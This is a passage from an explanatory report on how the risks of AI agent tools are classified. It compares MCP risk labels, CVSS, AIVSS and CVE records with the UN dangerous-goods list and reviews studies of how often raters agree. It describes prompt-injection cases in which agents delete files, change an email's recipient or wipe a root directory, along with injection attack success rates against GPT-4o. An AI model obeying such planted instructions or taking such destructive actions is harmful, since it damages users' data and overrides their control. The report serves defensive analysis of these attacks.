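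CVSS version 4.0 also has an optional "recovery" metric for whether a system can recover after an attack. The metric covers reversibility, the most familiar test of a dangerous agent tool, but it doesn't affect the score.

### How often scorers agree

FIRST intends CVSS scores not to depend on who does the scoring. To test this, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users, asking each to score a few vulnerabilities of common types. Respondents rated attack vector, user interaction and scope inconsistently, even for some of the most widespread flaws.

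One of these was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and the code runs in a visitor's browser. Scorers can reasonably disagree about whether visiting the page counts as user interaction and whether harm in the browser is outside the website's scope. The worked example above shows how much those two answers can affect the score.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Since each person scored several vulnerabilities, this doesn't mean that 68% of all ratings changed. Differences in expertise or employer can't explain the result, because each person's new ratings were compared with their own earlier ones.

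Participants' accuracy depended more on which metrics they were scoring than on their work experience or knowledge of the CVSS documents, which 30% had never read. This suggests that clearer questions would improve scoring more than better training would. Although 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful.

Two earlier studies, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, compared people's answers with the NVD's. Holm and Afridi surveyed 384 people using CVSS version 2, and 38% of the evaluations put a flaw in a different severity band from the NVD's. Allodi and colleagues had 73 people assess 30 flaws using version 3.0. Computer science students did worse than security students and professionals, but even the two better groups produced a wide range of scores. The researchers left out the scope metric because its own designers had trouble identifying the right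 answer. Both studies treated the NVD's answer as the standard, although the NVD's analysts were also making judgments.

The Office of Inspector General also ran a small test, in which two of its three cybersecurity specialists independently scored each of 72 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. The two specialists gave identical answers to all eight questions for only 8 (12%) of the 69 vulnerabilities they could analyse. An AI model was similarly inconsistent.

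The disagreement is smaller than that suggests, because two people who agree on each question 77% of the time would agree on all eight only about 12% of the time if their disagreements were independent. Different answers can also lead to the same score. In the worked example, requiring a click gives 8.8, and so does limiting the attacker to a neighbouring network instead of the whole internet. NIST replied that, unlike the inspectors' specialists, its own analysts get several months of training and have their scores double-checked.

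CVSS still has an advantage over MCP's risk labels when people disagree. A score comes with a string that records all eight answers, so a reader who expected 9.8 and sees 8.8 can find the answer that differs. MCP's "destructive" label gives the host no record of whether the tool's author was thinking about deletion, overwriting or something else.

### Flaws that attackers actually use

A severity score describes how bad an attack could be, not how likely it is. FIRST says that CVSS shouldn't be used to measure risk, but companies often use it that way because the number is easy to get. Scores also give security teams little help in deciding which flaws on a long list to fix first. Wunder and colleagues cite an analysis of flaws published between 1999 and 2009, which found that most had a medium score.

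Two other kinds of information help companies decide which flaws to fix first. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used, and US civilian agencies must fix them within two weeks. FIRST also maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A company might sensibly fix a flaw that has a CVSS score of 6.5 and is under attack before one that scores 9.8 but that nobody has tried to exploit. Abdullahi adds that companies should consider whether the affected system is exposed and how much the business depends on it.

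NIST doesn't always analyse flaws on the exploited list quickly. The Office of Inspector General looked at 226 flaws that CISA had added to the list before NIST had analysed them. It allowed NIST one weekday for each flaw and found that NIST took longer than that on 34% of them.

Assessments of agent tools could also separate how much damage a tool such as `delete_file` can do from how often agents call it wrongly. A tool with moderate effects that models frequently misuse may need an approval step more than a drastic one that they almost never call. Collections of AI incident reports provide some evidence, but the reports describe events such as the loss of a company's database and often don't identify the tool or how many times it had run without trouble.

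### AIVSS: a severity score for agents

OWASP, whose Top 10 list for agents doesn't grade individual tools, is also drafting the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 describes ten core risks of agents, ranked by how severe experts judged them to be, with "Agentic AI Tool Misuse" first.

In one OWASP scenario, similar to the cases in earlier sections, an agent with high privileges reads "clear cache" as an instruction to delete the root directory, which contains everything on the computer. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. OWASP attributes the damage to missing limits on how much the agent can affect, or to missing confirmation of destructive actions. This approach treats the lack of an approval step as a weakness in itself, one that can be scored.

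AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score for the underlying flaw and treats the agent as a "force multiplier". The scorer rates ten amplification factors, traits that can make the same flaw more harmful in an agent, such as acting with little supervision, controlling outside tools or keeping a memory between tasks. A threat multiplier and a mitigation factor then adjust the result.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates the principle. Suppose that each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and that together they close part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. A problem has a CVSS score of 7.0, and one assessor's ratings for the agent add up to 5 out of 10:

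```
7.0 + (10 − 7.0) × 5/10 = 8.5 (high)
```

A second assessor rates four of the factors half a point higher, for a total of 7:

```
7.0 + (10 − 7.0) × 7/10 = 9.1 (critical)
```

If the agent asks a person before every large deletion, and the assessors give this a mitigation factor of 0.8, the scores fall to 6.8 and 7.3. The assessors still put the agent in different bands, now medium and high.

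Nearly every input to the score is a judgment. Assessors answer the CVSS questions, which people already answer inconsistently, and then rate ten more traits and the quality of the defences. A company scoring its own agent has a reason to rate its defences highly. OWASP also warns about treating rankings as measurements. An agent rated 1 for autonomy isn't necessarily twice as autonomous as one rated 0.5, so the sum of such ratings has no exact meaning.

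AIVSS is still useful as a checklist because it prompts assessors to consider the agent's autonomy and safeguards as well as its software. But like the TrustX tiers, it grades a whole agent rather than a particular call.

### What CVE records about MCP servers

The CVE record CVE-2025-5276 identifies a flaw in the Markdownify server. The server's `webpage-to-markdown` tool takes a web address and returns the page as text, but it didn't check where the address led. An attacker could therefore get an agent to request a page on the server's private network, which outsiders can't normally reach. A developer added a check for private addresses, but a user pointed out ways around it.

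The `webpage-to-markdown` tool was supposed to fetch public pages but could be made to fetch private ones, which is the kind of flaw a CVE identifies. A `delete_file` tool that deletes whatever file the agent names may be far more dangerous, but it wouldn't get a CVE for that because it works as its author intended.

Shi, Fu and colleagues searched the NVD for "MCP" in February 2026 for their paper *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026). The search returned 116 entries, of which only 35 directly concerned open-source MCP servers. The researchers also searched 100 popular server projects on GitHub and found 18 more flaws in reports from users and developers. About a third of the 53 flaws therefore came from outside the NVD, and the researchers could easily have missed others.

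| Type of flaw | Number | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | Slip an extra command into a tool's input |
| Path traversal | 9 | Reach files outside the permitted folder |
| Unauthorised access | 6 | Use something without permission |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | Reach a private server through a user's browser |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 | Make the server fetch private addresses |
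| Code or SQL injection | 4 | Slip in program code or a database command |

In all of these, the attacker gets the server to do something its author didn't mean to allow. None describes a tool doing its intended job at the wrong moment, as happens when an agent obeys a planted instruction to delete someone's tax records.

The catalogue covers flaws that risk labels miss. A developer could honestly label a tool that converts web pages as read-only, and its approval dialog would look harmless. But if the tool has a command injection flaw, an attacker may be able to wipe the disk. Forty of the 53 flaws took effect when the agent called a tool, so a host that skips approval for read-only tools would have let some of these attacks through. Fixes took 37 days on average, and 4 of the 41 fixes examined left the flaw exploitable.

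Shi and colleagues also tried putting warnings about such flaws into the descriptions that the model reads. They attacked GPT-4o, an older model, with 792 malicious prompts. Without a warning, 56.6% of attempts succeeded. A general warning reduced this to 21.6%, and a warning that identified the tool's likely flaws reduced it to 6.7%. A warning about the wrong flaw still reduced it to 9.9%, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the model cautious. When the model had to review each call, the rate fell to 2.2% even without a warning.

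Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers instead of reading records. In July 2026 he confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, tested 414 of them and drew up 68 security advisories on GitHub. Only 19 were public when he wrote, because he gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before he discloses it. (GitHub can assign CVE identifiers, but an advisory isn't itself a CVE record.)

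Many of these servers don't last long enough for a catalogue to be much use. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. A CVE record lists which versions of a product to update, but someone who connected an agent to one of those servers may never have known which version the server was running.

He also counted 687 tools that let anyone run shell commands on the server. Most security researchers would call that a vulnerability, and the usual fix is to require a login. A login stops strangers from using the tool, but an agent with the password can still run any command.

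### Scoring a tool as if it were a flaw

CVSS could in principle score tools that have no flaw. Suppose the attacker is an agent that has obeyed a prompt injection and is working on the user's computer with ordinary privileges. Under version 3.1, a tool that can delete any of the user's files would score 7.1 (high) if the host runs it without asking. If the host asks first, user interaction becomes "required" and the score drops to 6.6 (medium). A tool that reads patient records without asking would score 5.5 (medium), because it affects only confidentiality.

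CVSS has one clear advantage over MCP's labels, which don't cover private data. It gives confidentiality the same weight as integrity and availability, so a tool that only reads data can still get a substantial score.

A base score is meant to be the same everywhere, so `delete_file` would score 7.1 both on a laptop with hourly backups and on a server with none. CVSS has an optional environmental score for such differences, but whoever runs the agent would have to calculate it. The 0.5-point reduction for an approval step is justified only if the person who answers the prompt is paying attention.

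If CVE were the only public record of dangerous agent behaviour, developers would also have an incentive to promise fewer protections. Suppose a host's maker promises to ask before every deletion, and a bug lets some deletions through. The bug breaks a stated protection, so it could get a CVE identifier and a high score. A competitor whose host never asks has broken no promise, so its deletions would get no identifier, even though its users are less safe.

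## Dangerous goods: the United Nations list

The United Nations list of dangerous goods includes acetone because it burns easily, and anyone who loads a drum of it onto a lorry needs to know that. A catalogue of flaws like CVE would have no reason to include acetone, since burning easily isn't a defect. A `delete_file` tool that works as its author intended is more like acetone than like a software bug, because it can do harm without being defective.

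The list is part of the Model Regulations, which a UN committee of experts has published in some form since 1956. They are recommendations to governments, not law, but the committee writes "shall" instead of "should" so that countries can copy the text directly into their own rules.

### Classes, numbers and packing groups

The United Nations' *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2019) sort goods into nine classes by type of hazard. The class numbers do not indicate how dangerous the goods are.

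| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explosives | Fireworks |
| 2 | Gases | Refrigerants |
| 3 | Flammable liquids | Acetone |
| 4 | Flammable solids, and substances that catch fire by themselves or give off flammable gas in water | Matches |
| 5 | Oxidising substances and organic peroxides | Calcium hypochlorite, a bleach |
| 6 | Toxic and infectious substances | Some pesticides |
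| 7 | Radioactive material | Uranium hexafluoride |
| 8 | Corrosive substances | Chromium oxychloride, used in tanning |
| 9 | Miscellaneous | Lithium batteries |

Most substances also have a packing group, which shows the degree of danger and helps determine the packaging they need. Group I means high danger, II medium and III low. Manufactured articles, such as batteries, have no packing group.

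Each entry in the list has a four-digit UN number and an official shipping name. The list can't name every product, so it has entries of four widths:

| What the entry covers | Example |
|---|---|
| One substance or article | UN 1090, acetone |
| A well-defined group of products | UN 1266, perfumery product |
| A chemical or technical family, "not otherwise specified" (n.o.s.) | UN 1987, alcohols, n.o.s. |
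| Anything else that meets the criteria of a class | UN 1993, flammable liquid, n.o.s. |

A shipper has to use the narrowest entry that fits, so even a newly invented solvent has a place in the list, provided somebody tests it. A denylist of shell commands has no equivalent, so a command that nobody thought to list will run.

### Who does the classifying

A national authority classifies goods where the rules require it. Otherwise the consignor, the company sending the goods, may classify them itself under criteria that other people wrote. A separate UN manual describes the tests, such as igniting a strip of powder and timing how fast it burns.

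Explosives get stricter treatment. Before a company can ship a new one, it must test the product under a set procedure and supply the results. Some products fail because they are too sensitive to transport. Fireworks come in too many varieties for the available facilities to test them all, so the UN provides a default table based on type, size and contents. A company can use the table instead of testing only if the authority agrees.

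A company that sends a sample to a laboratory because it doesn't know the hazard must assign a provisional class based on what it does know, and use the most severe packing group possible for the shipping name it chooses. MCP's defaults for unlabelled tools are similarly cautious, but the sample rule also limits the package to 2.5 kg and forbids packing the sample with other goods.

If a company finds through testing that a listed substance has a hazard the list omits, it can ship the substance with the extra warning once the national authority approves. The authority should then propose that the UN correct the list, and withdraw its approval if the UN rejects the proposal.

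### One solvent mixture by hand

The class of a flammable liquid depends mainly on its flash point, the lowest temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to ignite. Its packing group depends on both its flash point and the temperature at which it begins to boil.

| Packing group | Flash point (closed-cup test) | Initial boiling point |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any | 35 °C or below |
| II | Below 23 °C | Above 35 °C |
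| III | 23 °C to 60 °C | Above 35 °C |

Suppose a factory mixes equal parts of ethyl acetate and ethanol to make a degreaser. A laboratory measures a flash point of −1 °C and an initial boiling point of 72 °C.

1. The flash point is no higher than 60 °C, so the degreaser is a flammable liquid, Class 3.
2. It boils above 35 °C, which rules out packing group I. Its flash point is below 23 °C, so it belongs in group II.
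3. It isn't toxic or corrosive enough to meet the criteria of another class.
4. The list doesn't name this mixture. "Alcohols, n.o.s." and "esters, n.o.s." would each describe only half of it, so the shipper falls back on the general entry, UN 1993.

The core of the transport document would read:

```
UN 1993, FLAMMABLE LIQUID, N.O.S. (ethyl acetate, ethanol), 3, PG II
```

A shipper who uses a catch-all entry like this one normally has to add the technical names in brackets, so that the fire brigade knows which flammable substances are involved.

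The limits are exact, but the measurements are less precise. The UN warns that impurities can shift a flash point and that repeated runs of the same test often vary. A liquid with a flash point of about 23 °C could therefore be assigned to group II or group III. Disagreements about a CVSS score are harder to settle because no instrument can measure it.

Now suppose the factory adds an ingredient that makes the degreaser corrosive. It then meets the criteria of two classes, and a precedence table decides which comes first. These are some of its answers for flammable liquids:

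| | Also toxic (group II) | Also corrosive (group II) | Also corrosive (group I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flammable, group II** | Flammable | Flammable | Corrosive |
| **Flammable, group III** | Toxic | Corrosive | Corrosive |

The other hazard becomes a "subsidiary hazard", which the shipper also has to communicate. The stricter packing group applies, whichever class takes precedence. In an example from the US version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a liquid that is flammable at group II and toxic by mouth at group I travels as a flammable liquid in group I.

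A table like this would be useful for agent tools. One of the severity scales for agents described earlier gives priority to effects on other people, and another to irreversibility. Developers have no rule for which scale to follow when a tool call affects other people and is also irreversible.

### How an entry changes

Anyone proposing a new or amended entry fills in a standard data sheet with the substance's identity, properties and suggested classification. Governments and international organisations submit the data to a sub-committee of experts. According to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the sub-committee meets twice a year and the full committee once every two years.

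The session of November and December 2025 drew 23 states, six governmental organisations and 21 non-governmental ones, according to the *Bulletin of International Carriage by Rail* (2026) from OTIF, the intergovernmental body for international rail transport. Two of the session's decisions show how the experts work.

The list classed chromium oxychloride only as a corrosive (Class 8), although it can also make other materials burn fiercely. At its previous meeting, the sub-committee had rejected a proposal to move the substance to Class 5, the class for oxidisers, because it thought the data were insufficient. This time it kept the substance in Class 8 and added oxidising as a subsidiary hazard.

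The other decision loosened the rules. Seed cake, the residue left after pressing oil from soya beans and other seeds, can heat up and catch fire. The world produces more than 350 million tonnes a year, mostly for animal feed. Tests showed that cake with little oil can't ignite by itself, so the sub-committee exempted soya, rapeseed, sunflower and cotton seed cake with no more than 4% oil and 13% moisture. The older exemption covered only soya meal with up to 1.5% oil. If the list only grew, its warnings would gradually become less useful, just as approval prompts for agents become less useful when many are unnecessary.

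Once the full committee has adopted the changes, other bodies write them into the rules for each kind of transport. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) gives the dates for the 23rd edition, which the UN published in 2023:

| Transport | Countries or other parties bound | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 193 | 1 January 2025 |
| Sea | 167 | 1 January 2026 (voluntary from 2025) |
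| Road, under a mainly European agreement | 54 | 1 January 2025 |
| Rail, under OTIF's rules | 46 | 1 January 2025 |

These bodies have their own procedures. The Council of the EU explains that each party to the road agreement has a vote, but the working party has to decide mainly by consensus.

OTIF expects decisions made in late 2025 to reach the European road, rail and waterway rules only in 2029. National rules for domestic transport can lag much further behind. In May 2025, US rules followed the 22nd edition and Zambia's the 17th, while the Andean countries were drafting rules based on the 13th. The UN acknowledges that these gaps still cause problems when a shipment switches between kinds of transport.

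Faster updates would cause problems too. In the 1990s, the organisations responsible for the sea and rail rules complained that even a two-year cycle was hard to keep up with (United Nations, 1996). They had to translate every new text, and countries struggled to enforce rules that kept changing. The aviation bodies wanted to keep the two-year cycle so that the rules could follow technical progress. MCP's maintainers, who plan two releases a year, have a milder form of the same problem because some hosts haven't caught up.

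Money is also short. After a further 15% cut to the UN's budget, the sub-committee shortened each of its 2026 meetings by a day.

### Lithium batteries

Lithium batteries are an example of goods that fit the system badly. A damaged or faulty cell can overheat, catch fire and set off the cells around it, a process called thermal runaway.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2007 | The UN's 15th edition gives lithium-ion batteries their own entries, UN 3480 for batteries alone and UN 3481 for batteries with or in equipment. They had shared entries with lithium metal batteries |
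| 3 September 2010 | A UPS cargo plane carrying many lithium batteries catches fire and crashes in Dubai, killing both pilots |
| 10 December 2010 | The UN committee adopts further amendments on lithium batteries |
| 1 January 2015 | A ban on carrying lithium metal batteries alone as cargo on passenger aircraft takes effect |
| 1 April 2016 | A similar ban takes effect for lithium-ion batteries (UN 3480). On cargo aircraft, they may normally be charged to no more than 30% |
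| March 2017 | A UN working group starts on a new classification based on how batteries behave in tests |

The ban and the charge limit came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that writes the air rules, not from the committee behind the list. The Model Regulations allow the rules for each kind of transport to add requirements. A battery fire is much more dangerous on an aircraft in flight than in a lorry, which can pull over. Similarly, two hosts could reasonably set different approval rules for a tool with the same label.

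The charge limit regulates the battery's condition, not its type. A nearly empty battery has less energy to release if it fails, but its UN number is the same at 30% charge as at 100%. According to ICAO (2024), the UN sub-committee then set up its working group, which first met in Montréal, to consider a hazard-based system.

Nearly ten years later, the group still hasn't finished. The *Executive Summary of the 68th Session of the UN Sub-Committee of Experts* (2026) by Americase, which makes packaging for dangerous goods, describes the version that delegates discussed in July. Laboratories would force cells into thermal runaway and measure how far it spreads and how much heat and flammable gas it releases. The results would put each battery in one of five categories, A to E. Category E, for batteries that show little or no hazard, could bring much lighter rules and give manufacturers a reason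 to design safer products.

The plan would need ten to twelve new UN numbers, and the old and new systems would run side by side until at least 2032. The United States has separately proposed splitting Class 9 into four divisions, one of them for batteries. In July the sub-committee postponed both decisions to its next session, which was due to end on 1 December 2026.

Exemptions that are sensible individually can also create a danger together. Special Provision 188 exempts small lithium batteries from most of the rules. In July 2026, Germany, Singapore and other states, together with shipping and insurance bodies, warned the International Maritime Organization (IMO) that companies load many exempt batteries into one container. Their paper, IMO's *Batteries* (2026), calls this a significant safety gap because nothing on the outside of the container tells the crew what is inside. Each battery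 complies with the rules, just as each tool in the lethal trifecta can have an accurate label even though the combination is dangerous.

### When the shipper gets it wrong

Self-classification fails when a shipper is careless, ignorant or dishonest. The UPS plane was carrying at least three shipments of lithium-ion battery packs that belonged in Class 9, but the shippers hadn't declared them as dangerous goods.

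The best-known case dates from May 1996, when chemical oxygen generators started a fire in the hold of ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. The maintenance company SabreTech had sent the generators with paperwork that described them as empty. A court fined SabreTech $2 million, but an appeals court upheld only the conviction for failing to train its staff, and the fine fell to $500,000. Poor training is a real weakness in a system of self-classification, which depends on shippers knowing how to classify their goods.

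Nobody can count undeclared shipments directly, because the ones that arrive safely look like ordinary freight. Inspections give some idea of how often companies get classification and labelling wrong. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gave the main result of an EU-wide enforcement project in the title of *44 % of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations* (2019). The project covered the rules for selling chemicals, not those for transporting them, though both build on UN criteria. Inspectors also chose products and companies that suited the project, so ECHA warns in *Harmonised Enforcement Project REF-6 on classification and labelling of mixtures* (2019) that the results may not represent the whole market. Even half that rate would be a poor result for a field with published tests, legal duties and inspectors. People who write MCP servers have none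 of these unless they apply to a directory.

Online shopping has created a new group of untrained shippers, because anyone who returns a faulty power bank is sending dangerous goods. A working group at the July 2026 session agreed that consumers shouldn't have to meet a professional shipper's training requirements, and that whoever sets up the returns programme is best placed to classify the goods and choose the packaging. By the same reasoning, hosts and server authors would have to classify tools, rather than the person who clicks "approve".

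### One substance, several classifications

Honest and competent companies can disagree about classifications too. EU law requires manufacturers and importers to report how they classify hazardous substances, and ECHA publishes the results in an inventory. By 3 January 2011 it had received 3,114,835 notifications for 24,529 substances, according to *ECHA Received 3.1 Million Classification and Labelling Notifications* (2011). With an average of 127 notifications per substance, the inventory is a large, unintended test of whether companies that apply the same criteria reach the same classification.

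Companies often classify the same substance differently. When ECHA opened the inventory to the public, it said that some had done so and that it hadn't checked the quality of the entries. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, states that most substances in the inventory have numerous different classifications.

Some of these differences have a valid cause. *C&L Inventory*, from Ireland's health and safety regulator (HSA), explains that two companies may sell the same substance with different impurities, which can change the hazard. Other differences come from clerical errors, because software groups the notifications without anyone checking them. A reader who sees five classifications for one chemical can't easily tell which explanation applies.

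The EU first tried persuasion. EU law requires companies to make every effort to agree on a substance's classification, and in January 2013 ECHA opened an online platform with a discussion room for each substance. ECHA (2013) expected classifications to converge over time on one or a few entries per substance. It also planned to use the degree of disagreement to help decide which substances should get a harmonised classification, one that EU law sets and every company must use.

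Persuasion doesn't seem to have been enough. The European Commission (2022) lists self-classification among the subjects that officials and stakeholders discussed in December 2021, while the Commission was preparing to revise the law. Harmonised classification settles disputes, but regulators have to assess the evidence for each substance. That would be hard to do for tens of thousands of chemicals, and even harder for tools that their developers can rewrite overnight.

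Publishing the disagreements is still worth copying. If a directory showed that 40 servers label their message-archiving tool as destructive and 60 don't, developers would at least know that the definition was unclear, and the maintainers would know which definition to fix first.

### Where the comparison with agent tools holds

Much of the UN system would carry over to agent tools. Authors could apply common criteria to their own tools, with prior approval required only for the most drastic. The system could also include a catch-all category for tools nobody has named, a rule for tools with several hazards, and a way to correct errors in the list. None of this requires a central office to examine every tool.

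Agent tools are harder to test than chemicals. Acetone has about the same flash point whichever factory made it, and this doesn't change from year to year, so a laboratory can measure it once and everyone who handles the drum can rely on the result. A tool such as `delete_file` has no comparable fixed property, because its effect depends on the arguments of each call, its permissions and the other tools present, all of which can differ from one session to the next.

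MCP servers also change much faster, often within days, while an entry in the UN list takes years to amend. An agent using these servers may follow instructions hidden in a web page, a risk that a chemical such as acetone doesn't pose.

Chemicals aren't quite as simple as this contrast suggests. The UN notes that packaging often has a decisive effect on the hazard of explosives, and that a fairly minor change to a box can turn a lesser hazard into a mass explosion hazard. Explosives are therefore classified together with their packaging, and a company that designs a new type of package may have to repeat the classification procedure.

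Something similar could work for tools. An author could classify `delete_file` as low-risk only inside a sandbox, with a token limited to one folder and a tested backup. If any of those conditions changed, the classification would lapse and the host would go back to asking for approval. Authors could already state such conditions in a tool's description, but none of MCP's four labels covers them, and a host would need some way to verify them.

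Combinations of tools are harder to handle. Dangerous goods rules require shippers to keep apart substances that could react with each other, which works because packages have labels and someone plans the load before the ship leaves. But an agent's user can connect another server in the middle of a session, after the agent has read customer records.

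## Whether separate judgments add up to coherent coverage

Most shippers classify their own goods, but they all apply the same published criteria, so acetone is shipped as UN 1090 no matter who sends it. The people who classify agent tools have no shared criteria. The table compares the six kinds of list for agents with the two older systems.

| Case | What it classifies | Who classifies | Criteria | Who checks | Contesting an error | Updates | The unlisted |
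|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP labels | Tools | Server's author | Four yes-or-no definitions | Nobody routinely | No procedure | Up to twice a year | Hosts should assume the worst |
| Directories | Tools | Developer, then OpenAI or Anthropic | Each company's definitions | Scans, sometimes people | Developer resubmits or emails | When the company chooses | No listing, but users may still connect |
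| Approval defaults | Tool calls | Makers of servers and hosts | Their own | Nobody routinely | Bug report | Each release | Usually runs |
| Command rules | Shell commands | Host's maker, employer, user | Text patterns, sandbox limits, written policies | Maker's tests, outside researchers | User adds a rule | Each release, or a click | Claude Code asks; Codex relies on its sandbox |
| Browser rules | Kinds of action | Model developer, then the model | Words such as "critical" | Developer's tests | No procedure | Each new model or policy | The model judges |
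| Frameworks | Tools, systems or uses | Agencies, then each organisation | Tiers or categories | Mostly the organisation itself | Comments on drafts | Months to years | Usually no extra rule |
| CVE and CVSS | Software flaws | Often the vendor | A fixed set of questions | NIST, for some flaws | Ask NIST for a second score | Daily | No public record |
| UN list | Goods | Usually the shipper | Published tests | National authorities | National approval, then a UN decision | Every two years | Catch-all entries |

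Shippers and software vendors also self-classify, but with agent tools, other parties rarely check the result.

Appeals will mostly correct labels that are too strict, because developers have little reason to complain that their own labels are too lenient. OpenAI lets developers appeal when it rejects or removes a plugin. Users can report a plugin as harmful or misleading, and OpenAI may then investigate, but OpenAI describes no way for users to challenge a particular label.

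Only the UN list sorts unlisted items by how dangerous they are, because it uses test results to assign them to catch-all entries. MCP's defaults treat every unlabelled tool alike, and they matter only if the host acts on them. Yao and colleagues found that in 39 of the 41 hosts they studied, a "destructive" label made no difference to whether the host asked the user. Those hosts either asked with or without the label or never asked.

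### Three actions under six lists

Suppose an agent works for a small gardening firm. It emails a quote to a customer, deletes an old file from a project folder, and submits a permit application through a form on the council's public website. The table shows how each list would treat these actions. Some entries are interpretations, because few of the lists name these actions. "Conflict" means that lists or products classify an action differently, and "gap" means that nobody has clearly classified it.

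| Case | Send the email | Delete the file | Submit the form | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP labels | Not destructive | Destructive | No tool to label if the agent clicks a button | **Gap** over forms |
| Directories | OpenAI: destructive. Anthropic: unclear | Destructive | OpenAI: open-world, and destructive if irreversible. Anthropic: unclear | **Conflict** with MCP over email |
| Approval defaults | VS Code asks; Cline doesn't | VS Code asks; Cline doesn't | The same, if a tool submits it | **Conflict** between hosts |
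| Command rules | Claude Code and Codex ask | Claude Code asks; Codex doesn't | Both ask | **Conflict** over deletion |
| Browser rules | Operator probably asks; Claude asks only if it suspects a prompt injection | The same | Depends on how the model sees the form | **Gap** over unforeseen forms |
| Frameworks | Stanford and AWS require approval | Stanford requires approval; AWS gives two answers | Approval, if it counts as an external message | **Conflict** within AWS |

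The lists disagree most about how to label the email, but the disagreement often has little effect. Hosts that ask for confirmation before running anything except read-only tools will hold the email whether or not sending it counts as destructive. OpenAI's *Plugins* likewise requires developers to mark any tool that sends data outside as one that writes, so that the host can ask for confirmation. The destructive label matters more in a host that asks only about destructive tools.

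Every list that labels tools classifies deleting a file as destructive, but whether an agent can do it unattended still varies. Codex would ask before an MCP tool labelled destructive deleted a file, but it would let the agent delete the same file with `rm` in the project folder without asking. AWS's two schemes differ if the file is under version control, because only one of them lets reversible actions run unattended.

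The permit form is the worst covered. OpenAI's review requirements treat a tool that submits forms as open-world, but those requirements apply to plugins. When an agent submits the form in a browser, the model has to recognise that the click commits the firm to something. None of these labels or rules reflects what else the agent has read in the session, so a planted instruction could change the email's recipient without changing how the email is classified.

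### How often raters agree

Some of these conflicts might disappear if people applied the definitions more carefully. In several recent studies, people or AI models labeled the same tools, and most of these studies report one of two statistics.

Kappa corrects agreement for chance. Suppose two people label 100 tools and agree on 90. If each calls half the tools dangerous, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If each calls only ten dangerous, chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.44. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. A weighted kappa treats small disagreements on a rating scale as less serious than large ones.

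Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement among the raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the tools at random. If raters disagree in 6% of comparisons where chance would give 50%, alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.50 = 0.88. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skip some tools. For both statistics, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

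Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, chose 120 of 538 tools from 36 MCP servers, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently recorded what each tool does (such as read, delete, send or spend), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects anyone or anything beyond the user's environment.

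*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* needed labels for 3,264 tools. An AI model drafted the labels, and the researchers clarified their labelling guide after checking a sample. An outside rater then labelled 150 tools without seeing the study's labels.

For *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, three AI models rated 6,108 tools from two collections on its five-level scale. The researchers used the middle label when the models differed by one level and reviewed larger differences themselves. A human expert on agents then labelled a random sample of 150 tools.

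| Study | Raters | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Three people | Kind of action, 120 tools | α = 0.88 |
| Yan | Three people | Sensitive data and outside effects, same tools | κ = 0.89 |
| Privilege study | One person against the final labels | Read, write or administer, 150 tools | 82%, κ = 0.70 |
| Retrieval study | Three AI models | Five risk levels, 2,032 tools (UltraTool) | α = 0.52 |
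| Retrieval study | Three AI models | Five risk levels, 4,076 tools (Seal-Tools) | α = 0.86 |
| Retrieval study | One person against the final labels | Five risk levels, 150 tools | 60%, weighted κ = 0.36 |
| Yao and colleagues | Two people, jointly, against AI models | Destructive or not, 56 tools | 91%, κ = 0.75 |

People seem to agree well about what a tool does and less well about how dangerous it is. The high figure for Seal-Tools is an exception, but its tools have standardised descriptions and 98% of them are in the two lowest risk levels, so it has few tools that people are likely to argue about.

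In the retrieval study, most of the cases where the expert differed from the final labels by two or more levels involved tools whose descriptions didn't make clear what personal, financial or health data they could reach. The expert rated these tools as riskier. Yan's raters answered a separate question about sensitive data and agreed closely on the answers. The two studies used different tools and raters, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that several factual questions work better than one overall grade.

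Some actions have no single right label, even under a detailed guide. Six people labelled agents' thoughts and actions for *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents recognise risk. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.742. The researchers dropped three samples because the agent's action "admitted multiple defensible labels".

Judging calls an agent has already made may be easier. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), raters scored the risk of agents' tool calls from 0 to 3 and gave the same score 91.5% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance, so it could be high simply because most of the calls were harmless. Counting adjacent scores as agreement raises the figure only to 91.7%, so raters who disagreed were nearly always at least two points apart.

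High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct. Yan's raters saw only each tool's name, description and argument format, and the risk levels in the retrieval study came from names and descriptions alone. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) points out that a description can differ from what the code does even when nobody intends an attack. So three careful raters could agree on the same wrong label. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by having their raters work from the code.

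### Different guides for the same tool

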